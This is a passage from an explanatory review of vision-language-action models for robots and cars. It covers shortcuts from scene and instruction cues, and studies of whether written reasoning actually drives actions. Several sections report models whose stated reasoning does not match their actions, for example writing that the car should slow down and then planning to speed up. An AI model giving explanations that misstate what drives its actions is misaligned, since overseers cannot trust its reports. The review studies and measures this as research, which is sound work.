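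On the ten Object tasks of LIBERO-PRO with swapped items, the share of episodes that included a reach rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Each movement also takes about 50% longer to compute.

An earlier guidance method, CAG, resembles contrastive decoding. It adds a multiple of v − v(no instruction), which strengthens everything the instruction contributes. In π0.5 that includes the pull towards the object's old place. On the alphabet soup task, π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 attempts without CAG and in 5 of 50 with it. In most of the other attempts with CAG, the gripper closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

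PSG needs controls like the random regions researchers tried with HINT, and Zhang and colleagues ran several. Subtracting the grounding effect instead of adding it lowered the reaches from 42 to 23 out of 200. Applying PSG to π0, whose attention doesn't follow objects, produced only six reaches in 500 episodes. Strengthening the grounding effect alone gave 89 reaches out of 200, removing the direct effect alone gave 75, and doing both gave 105. These results are far better evidence that PSG works for the stated reason than there ever was for HINT and SCR.

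The gain is uneven across items, though. Five items account for all but one of the 153 extra reaches, and the milk alone accounts for 46. PSG produced no reaches for the BBQ sauce, the salad dressing or the ketchup. The attention to the BBQ sauce was already weak, so PSG had little to amplify. Some of the test episodes were also used to choose a and b. On the rest, success roughly doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, a smaller gain than the headline figure.

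PSG's effect also depends on how far the object has moved. In a separate set of scenes, with Object items more than 30 centimetres from their training place, PSG raised the reaches from 0 to only 17 out of 246. On similar Goal scenes, replacing the grounding effect with a push towards the object's true position raised reaches from PSG's 50% to 81%. The arm could evidently make many of those movements, but the policy's own signal was too weak to start them.

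### When the picture predicts the instruction

The scene shortcut arises because people usually collect robot demonstrations by repeating one task many times in one setting, so a picture of the setting is enough to predict the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on camera images without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

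This reverses the situation in visual question answering. A robot policy can ignore the words because the picture already predicts them, so vision is the shortcut. The counterpart to the blind baseline is a baseline without language.

Lian and colleagues express the limit in terms of information:

I(instruction; action | image) = H(instruction | image) − H(instruction | image, action) ≤ H(instruction | image)

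The left side measures how strongly the action depends on the instruction once the image is fixed. The right side is the entropy H, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If each scene has only one task, no uncertainty remains, so the right side is zero and the left side must be too. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the policy has something to learn from the instruction.

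LIBERO contains both situations. On Spatial, Object and Long, where each scene goes with a single task, the policy without instructions scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%. On Goal, where several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, it scored 9.8%. That is about what an arm would get by picking one of ten tasks at random. The policy with instructions scored 97.4% there, so the same kind of model does use language when the scene leaves the task open. (Fei and colleagues report that a blank instruction seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on Long. This is difficult to reconcile with the Goal result, since nothing in a shared scene indicates which task to do.)

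A high score without instructions has the same limits as a blind score, and Lian and colleagues overstate the evidence from a third experiment. They trained a policy without instructions on more varied recordings, and it scored close to zero on SimplerEnv, a simulated test with unfamiliar visuals. They call this result the key evidence for the shortcut, but the ordinary policy scored 55.2% on the same test. If anything, the contrast suggests that instructions made a large difference to the ordinary policy.

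Their remedy, LangForce, aims to reward actions that reveal which instruction the robot received:

log p(instruction | image, action) − log p(instruction | image)

If the instruction has a probability of 0.1 given the image alone and 0.8 given the image and action together, the difference in log probability is ln 8, or 2.08. If the probability given the image alone is already 0.9, the difference cannot exceed 0.11. LangForce uses a vision-only branch to discount what the image alone predicts, while RUBi and learned-mixin do the reverse with a question-only branch.

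The published training equations don't quite do this. In place of the action, they use trainable tokens that draw on the image but have no access to the instruction, so the tokens can't contain anything about the instruction that isn't already in the image. The equations also hold the second term fixed during each update, so the remaining term only trains the model to predict the instruction from the image. That may well preserve the model's language ability, and Lian and colleagues report that LangForce could still hold a conversation after robot training while the ordinary policy could not. But it doesn't directly penalise a policy for ignoring its instruction.

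The gains look solid. LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% and on RoboCasa to 52.6%. The extra tokens alone accounted for about two points of the SimplerEnv gain. On a real Franka arm, with 30 attempts at each of four kinds of vegetable, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the ordinary policy in 71. With coloured blocks, LangForce succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts on familiar colours, compared with 21 for the ordinary policy, and in 9 of 30 on a colour absent from the demonstrations, compared with 2. The tasks involved only picking things up and putting them down.

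### Words that trigger movements

A word can also become tied to a direction of movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a simulated benchmark with ten basic tasks and 60 variations of them. In one task, the arm has to choose between two objects, one above the other. The instruction identifies the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). Training covered all the objects and positions, but the test combined them with instructions in new ways. These are the percentages of attempts in which the arm grasped the correct object:

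| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so a score of 5% means that something steered Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 away from the right object, as with the yes/no scores on VQA-CP. The researchers trace this to the word "red", which went with a downward movement in training. The model still moved down when the red object was on top. The perfect scores for position are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear, because a model that only linked "top" with an upward movement would also score 100%. Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object whatever the instruction, so its 95% on "red" reflects where the red object was.

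The benchmark also tests whether models habitually repeat the order of actions they saw in training. During training, the arm packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. At test time, the instruction asked for fries and then a drink. The three models succeeded in 0% to 15% of attempts, and typically failed because they reached for the burger first. Balancing objects and places in the training data would not remove this habit, since it concerns which action usually comes first.

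Poor perception may cause some of these errors. The researchers measured how well a vision-language model could point to a described location as they adapted it for robot control. Shrinking the model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered the score from 27.5 to 6.0. Training on spatial and robot data raised it to 29.5, but restricting the input to a single small image, as fast robot control often requires, lowered it to 7.5. Poor perception fits π0 better than π0.5, whose attention still follows moved objects. The measurements come from questions about still pictures, so they don't show how much each loss contributed to the arm's mistakes.

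The same researchers also tested a real arm, an SO101, but only with π0.5 and only after 100 demonstrations. When they moved the target, the arm went to coordinates it had learned in training. In a task with a lemon and a mangosteen, they removed the mangosteen, and the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on the empty spot where the mangosteen had been. The results are mostly descriptive, without success rates. They make it unlikely that the failure is limited to simulation, but they give little idea of how common it is, particularly in a policy given more than 100 demonstrations.

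Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the internal states of π0.5 and a newer Nvidia model, GR00T N1.7, to find which words affect the predicted movement. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction by replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, or deleting the instruction. In *activation patching*, they ran the model on the altered instruction, copied in one layer's internal state from a run on the original instruction, and measured how the prediction error changed.

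Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, but only weakly to an instruction that named an absent object. For GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This seems to conflict with the finding that a new object name sends π0.5's arm to a new place. The policy may rely on the scene when it has no remembered place for an unfamiliar object. The recordings also come from the Long tasks, where the scene alone nearly always determines the task.

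Much of the evidence comes from attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching with less compute. For GR00T N1.7, the results of the two methods matched closely, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and for reversed directions one method showed the error rising while the other showed it falling, so the layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are weak evidence. The study did not run the models on a real or simulated robot, so it shows that a word changes the prediction, but not whether the change would send the arm to the right place.

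### The remembered place as the frequent answer

These failures resemble the question-type priors of visual question answering, but a different cue does the work in each case:

| Failure | Cue | What takes the place of the frequent answer | What the model neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-type prior | Opening words of the question | "Yellow" or "2" | The relevant part of the picture |
| Instruction shortcut | Name of the object | The spot where it stood in training | Where it stands in the current picture |
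| Scene shortcut | Familiar scene | The task demonstrated there | The instruction |

The instruction shortcut is more like the language prior in visual question answering, because in both cases words retrieve something memorised and the current image has too little influence. The robot's training data are even more one-sided than the hundred bananas, 20 of which were not yellow. In the Object tasks, each requested item is in the same place in every demonstration, without exceptions, so a policy that memorises the place makes no errors on the training data. Trial and error can supply some exceptions, which may be why reinforcement learning helped a simulated arm cope with objects that moved.

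In a familiar scene, the object is where the policy remembers it, so reaching from memory works as well as reaching by sight. Zhang and colleagues repeated their blocking experiment in the original LIBERO scenes. π0.5 reached the object in 249 of 250 episodes with the direct pathway blocked and in 213 with the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway is nearly enough by itself, so success in these scenes is almost no evidence of which one the policy is using. Ordinary test sets for visual question answering had the same flaw.

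Lian and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations in scenes where several tasks are possible. This pairs each scene with several instructions, much as visual question answering can pair each question with a second image. On the Goal tasks, it gets policies to use the instruction, but the instruction shortcut remains if the objects never move. In rearranged Goal scenes, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 14% for π0. To discourage both shortcuts, the training data would have to vary the task within each scene and the position of each object.

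The small number of tasks makes any such remedy hard to judge. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official LIBERO-PRO procedure as 20 attempts at each of ten tasks, or 200 episodes for each kind of change. Those episodes still cover only ten tasks, so if a method solves one more task completely, its score rises by ten points.

With only two training positions, a policy can also succeed by lucky guesses, as models could on yes/no questions in VQA-CP. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0's grounding pathway, which lets the object's name guide the policy through the image, the gripper began to close at the *other* training position in 72 of 200 episodes. The requested object happened to be there in 31 of them. Task successes rose from 0 to 22 even with this pathway blocked.

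## Robots and driving systems that write out reasoning before acting

The robot policies that reached for where an object used to be turned a camera image and an instruction directly into movement. Other vision-language-action models first write a chain of thought, such as "the exit sign points right, so the car should turn right". Developers hope that this text improves the action and lets people check the reason for it. But a false sentence can lead to a wrong action, and the text may not affect the action at all.

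### Reasoning first or deciding first

A model that outputs both a reasoning text and an action can write them in either order. If it reasons first,

P(reasoning, action | image, instruction) = P(reasoning | image, instruction) × P(action | reasoning, image, instruction)

If it decides first and explains afterwards,

P(reasoning, action | image, instruction) = P(action | image, instruction) × P(reasoning | action, image, instruction)

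The left sides are the same, so a model that had learned this joint probability perfectly would choose each action equally often in both orders. Real models learn it imperfectly, and a false sentence in the reasoning can change the action only if the model writes it before choosing the action.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In their navigation task, a car in an underground garage follows signs to places such as the exit or the lifts, and the model outputs a command such as "turn right". In their path task, the model outputs five points on the way to a target such as a parked car.

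They first took a model that reasons before deciding and replaced its reasoning with a fixed text about a right-turn exit sign. The text ended with "turn right" whatever the picture showed. The F1 score, which combines the share of the model's commands that are correct with the share of correct commands it finds, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then kept the model's own description of each scene and reversed only the direction words, so "turn left" became "turn right". This time the score fell to 16.80%.

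The image and the model stayed the same, so the text must have caused the collapse. The reversed directions don't rule out simple copying of words, although Lin and colleagues argue that they do. The original reasoning texts end with the decision itself, so a model that copied "turn right" from the last sentence would produce the same result. A better test would reverse the arrow in the description of the sign and leave out the final decision.

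False text did much less harm on the path task, raising the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A sentence can fully specify a turn, but these sentences did not include the path's five coordinates.

### What the image and the text contribute

Lin and colleagues define two measures:

visual contribution = log P(correct action | image, instruction) − log P(correct action | black image, instruction)

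reasoning contribution = log P(correct action | image, instruction, reasoning) − log P(correct action | image, instruction, blank reasoning)

Blank reasoning replaces the words with meaningless filler tokens. If the logarithms are natural, a contribution of 1.81 means that the reasoning made the correct action about six times as likely, for example by raising its probability from 0.15 to 0.90.

| Task and order | Visual contribution | Reasoning contribution | Result |
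|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, reasoning first | 0.25 | 1.81 | F1 72.14% |
| Navigation, deciding first | 1.27 | 0.00 | F1 74.50% |
| Path, reasoning first | 0.48 | 0.09 | Error 1.83 m |
| Path, deciding first | 0.62 | 0.00 | Error 1.80 m |

The zeros follow from the order of the output, since text that comes after an action cannot influence it. The rise in visual contribution on the navigation task is more informative, but the low value for reasoning first doesn't show that the model ignored the picture, because it may have used the picture to write the text, which stays in place when the picture is blacked out.

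### When reasoning first helped

The same study tested three versions of one model with different amounts of earlier training. These are their F1 scores on the navigation task, in per cent:

| Earlier training | No reasoning | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic link between images and language | 63.73 | 68.89 |
| The same, plus general driving data | 70.40 | 69.13 |
| The same, plus traffic signs and markings | 73.49 | 72.14 |

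Reasoning before acting raised the weakest version's score by five points and lowered the stronger versions' scores by a little over one. Lin and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes up for a poor understanding of the scene but interferes with a good one.

The quality of the reasoning text also mattered. When they trained the strongest version on shorter texts without irrelevant details, it scored 73.85% with reasoning first, slightly better than with no reasoning. Its path error fell to 1.74 metres, compared with 1.80 metres for deciding first. Reasoning first therefore gave their lowest path error, which doesn't fit their advice to keep reasoning from interfering with the action, although a model that decides first might also improve with the shorter texts.

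In robot manipulation, OpenVLA did better when it reasoned first than in an earlier result without reasoning, but it did slightly better still when it decided first. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded 67.1% of the time when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it decided first, compared with 62.0% in the earlier result.

Lin and colleagues caution that reasoning first and deciding first differ in training as well as in use. A model that reasons first learns to choose actions given a correct reasoning text, while a model that decides first learns to choose them from the image and instruction alone. To separate the effects of training and use, they propose training a model to reason first and then making it decide first, but they report no results for this test.

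Their closest substitute is a model they trained on an equal mixture of both orders. With the same parameters, it scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first. The order at test time can therefore affect the score by itself, at least for a model trained on both. They also tested two general video models on three benchmarks, changing only the requested order. Deciding first scored higher in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 points.

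### Plans that ignore the text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found almost the opposite of the collapse in the garage. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write reasoning and then plan a car's path for the next three seconds. Besides the camera images, the model received a text with the car's speed, recent positions and route. These are its scores out of 100 for how closely its plans matched human driving:

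| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, reasoning | 92.56 |
| The same, with a contradictory decision put into the reasoning | 92.39 |
| The same, with contradictory images | 92.36 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Trained without images or reasoning | 92.92 |
| Trained without motion and route data | 54.56 |

A car's speed and recent positions largely predict where it will be in three seconds, so the images and the reasoning could add little. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, the planned path turned the other way in every case they checked, while the written reasoning still supported the original direction. Further training with GRPO, which rewarded accurate plans, did not restore the connection between the reasoning and the plan.

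In the garage, the instruction did not give the direction, so the model had to get it from the picture or from its own text. The two studies suggest that reasoning controls an action when the input contains no easier source for that action, and otherwise has little effect.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also found that the planned path of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, stayed the same when they gave it contradictory reasoning texts, though they tested only one scene. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation between path error and accuracy on questions about what causes a car's behaviour (r = −0.1). Because the models are so few and so different, the correlation is weak evidence about whether any particular model uses its reasoning.

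### Reasoning that improves a decision and reasoning that determines it

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves the action and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produces the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. In the garage, the reasoning largely determined the strongest model's commands but made them slightly worse. In Song and colleagues' planner, the reasoning was neither functional nor faithful.

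Under a strict definition of faithfulness, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in a model's text must make the car turn right. The text is then a reliable guide to what the car will do, but the car will also act on a false sentence.

One study compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. A person judged whether each reasoning text fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse, so better driving was not evidence of better reasoning.

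Their remedy is Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates whether two parts of an output are consistent. It checks five links:

1. The scene and its written description.
2. The description and the reason for the manoeuvre.
3. The reason and the chosen manoeuvre, such as yielding.
4. The manoeuvre and the planned path.
5. The reason and the planned path.

During GRPO training, the reward is

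R = −path error + Σ λ × log P(link is consistent)

plus a term for correct format. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. On about 20,000 drives in Germany, all five links were consistent in 27.7% of outputs before this training, in 43.4% after training for path accuracy and format, and in 61.4% after training with Pinocchio. The average path error was 6.12, 4.17 and 4.32 metres respectively. Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's own preferences.

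Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model could choose a path by other means and then write a matching explanation. They therefore used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. With Pinocchio training, the path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and the reasoning did in 18.2%, but both responded suitably and matched each other in only 7.6%. So in most scenes where the path responded, the text did not account for the response.

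The headline improvement of 1.6 times over Alpamayo-1.5 is the difference between about five scenes and three. In one instructive example, a cyclist appeared in the road, and the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up.

### DeepThinkVLA and the case for reasoning

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, argue that written reasoning helps a robot if two conditions hold. The first, *decoding alignment*, requires the model to write its reasoning one token at a time but produce all the numbers for a stretch of movement at once. The second, *causal alignment*, requires training to reward the reasoning and movement together when the robot completes the task.

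The model builds on π0-FAST, a policy that produces its actions token by token. Adding reasoning to π0-FAST while still producing actions this way lowered its average success on LIBERO from 85.5% to 81.3% and made it four times slower. The new model, which writes out reasoning but produces its actions in parallel, reached 96.8% after imitating demonstrations. Further training with GRPO raised the average to 97.0%. It rewarded completed tasks and gave a small bonus for correct format, but did not reward the content of the reasoning.

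The best evidence that reasoning helps is a control that omits it from both training stages and keeps everything else the same. The control scored 93.8%, so reasoning accounts for 3.2 points of the final score. Most of the improvement over π0-FAST came from other changes.

Much of that benefit seems to come from training with the reasoning rather than from writing it during the task. When Yin and colleagues replaced the final model's reasoning with meaningless placeholders, the model still succeeded 96.5% of the time. Random text lowered success to 85.1%, so the policy does not simply ignore wrong text. Success fell most, to 60.2%, on the Goal tasks, where the scene alone does not show which task to do.

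Yin and colleagues claim that reasoning learned by imitation has no influence on the action until reinforcement learning connects them. Their main evidence is a test with new limits on how far the arm's joints can move. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Training and text during the test | Ordinary LIBERO | New joint limits |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5 | 53.9 |
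| Imitation, reasoning | 96.8 | 64.8 |
| Imitation, placeholders | 96.4 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, placeholders | 96.5 | 68.8 |

They point out that the imitating model lost about 32 points under the new limits, as much as π0-FAST did. But it lost another 4.3 points when its reasoning was removed under those limits, slightly more than the 3.8 points the reinforcement-trained model lost. So the text already influenced the action before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised success by about eight points with or without readable reasoning, so it seems to have made the policy more robust in general.

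On LIBERO-Plus, the version trained only by imitation succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for π0-FAST, and adding reinforcement learning barely changed its success rate. Reinforcement learning helped more on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulation with two arms, where success rose from 52.5% to 59.3%. Yin and colleagues report a 21.7-point lead there over π0-FAST, which they describe as the strongest rival. But their own results for π0 average about 49%, so the lead over π0 is only about ten points.

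They also tried the model on a real two-armed robot, where it succeeded in 45% of 60 attempts. That version was trained only by imitation, because trial and error on a real arm would have been unsafe.

### Correct plans that the arm does not carry out

A robot can also write a correct plan and then do something else. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do What You Say* where the robot's written plan is to pick up the soup, but its arm picks up the cream cheese. They trained a version of π0 to write such plans. On familiar LIBERO tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements that followed.

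Their method, SEAL, checks the movements before the robot makes them:

1. The policy writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten possible movement sequences for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each would end.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the camera viewpoint and background changed, it succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. These gains depend on a simulator that predicts outcomes almost perfectly. A real robot would have to replace the simulator with a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings. SEAL also needs at least one suitable movement among its candidates.

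SEAL can correct an arm that departs from a good plan, but it cannot correct a bad plan. If the text named the cream cheese by mistake, SEAL would favour the movements that picked it up.

### "The road is clear"

Suppose a large box lies in a car's lane, and the camera image shows it. The car's model has learned from drives in which the road was nearly always clear. With this image, it writes "there is a box ahead" 80% of the time and "the road is clear" 20% of the time. After mentioning the box it brakes 98% of the time, and after writing that the road is clear it brakes 10% of the time. If it reasons first,

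P(brake) = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.804

Once the system has written "the road is clear", its chance of braking is only 10%, because the false sentence influences its action more than the box that is still in the image.

Now suppose that the same model brakes 90% of the time when it decides before writing its explanation. It may then write "the road is clear", which would mislead readers, but the car would already be braking. Deciding first is safer here because a false explanation can't cancel the decision.

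This depends on how well the model decides without the text. If it braked only 70% of the time when it decided before reasoning, reasoning first would be safer on average, because the correct sentence would help more often than the false one did harm. This could explain why reasoning helped the weakest model in the garage. A planner like Song and colleagues' might drive on whether it reasons or decides first, because its recent speed predicts that it will keep moving.

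The proposed remedies would also treat the false sentence "the road is clear" differently. SEAL's check would favour driving on, since that matches the text. Pinocchio compares the text with the image, so it could penalise the sentence during training, though its accuracy on that comparison was only 81%.

### Old language prior or a different failure

This may well be the same language prior seen in visual question answering. The model may write "the road is clear" because nearly all its training texts described clear roads, just as a visual question answering model answers "yellow" when shown a green banana. The action may follow the sentence for a similar reason. In Lin and colleagues' training data, a correct text containing the decision always came before the command, so copying the decision was easier than interpreting the signs, and no example penalised copying. If so, the remedy is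 more varied data, with more blocked roads and some false sentences followed by the right action.

This may be a different failure from the one in visual question answering, because the model writes the misleading words itself and they can change with the picture, whereas in visual question answering they are in the question and stay the same for every picture. Even a model with no preference for clear roads could fail to make out a distant box, write a false sentence as a result, and drive into the box because it acted on that sentence. The remedy can also differ, since the model trained on both orders improved by 2.3 points when only the order changed.

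The argument that this is a different failure is stronger for the step from sentence to action. A model that follows its own text will act on a false sentence just as readily whether it came from a misreading or a prior, much as reasoning models kept their old answers after Shi and colleagues swapped the picture. The false sentence may still come from a language prior, as in visual question answering. Researchers could test this by counting how often the model writes "the road is clear" with the box in view, with the box edited out, and with a black image. If the rate hardly changed, a prior would be the likely source, provided that the model could detect the box. Lin and colleagues supplied the false text themselves, so the fall from 72.14% to 11.84% measures how strongly the model follows a false sentence, but not how often it would write one.
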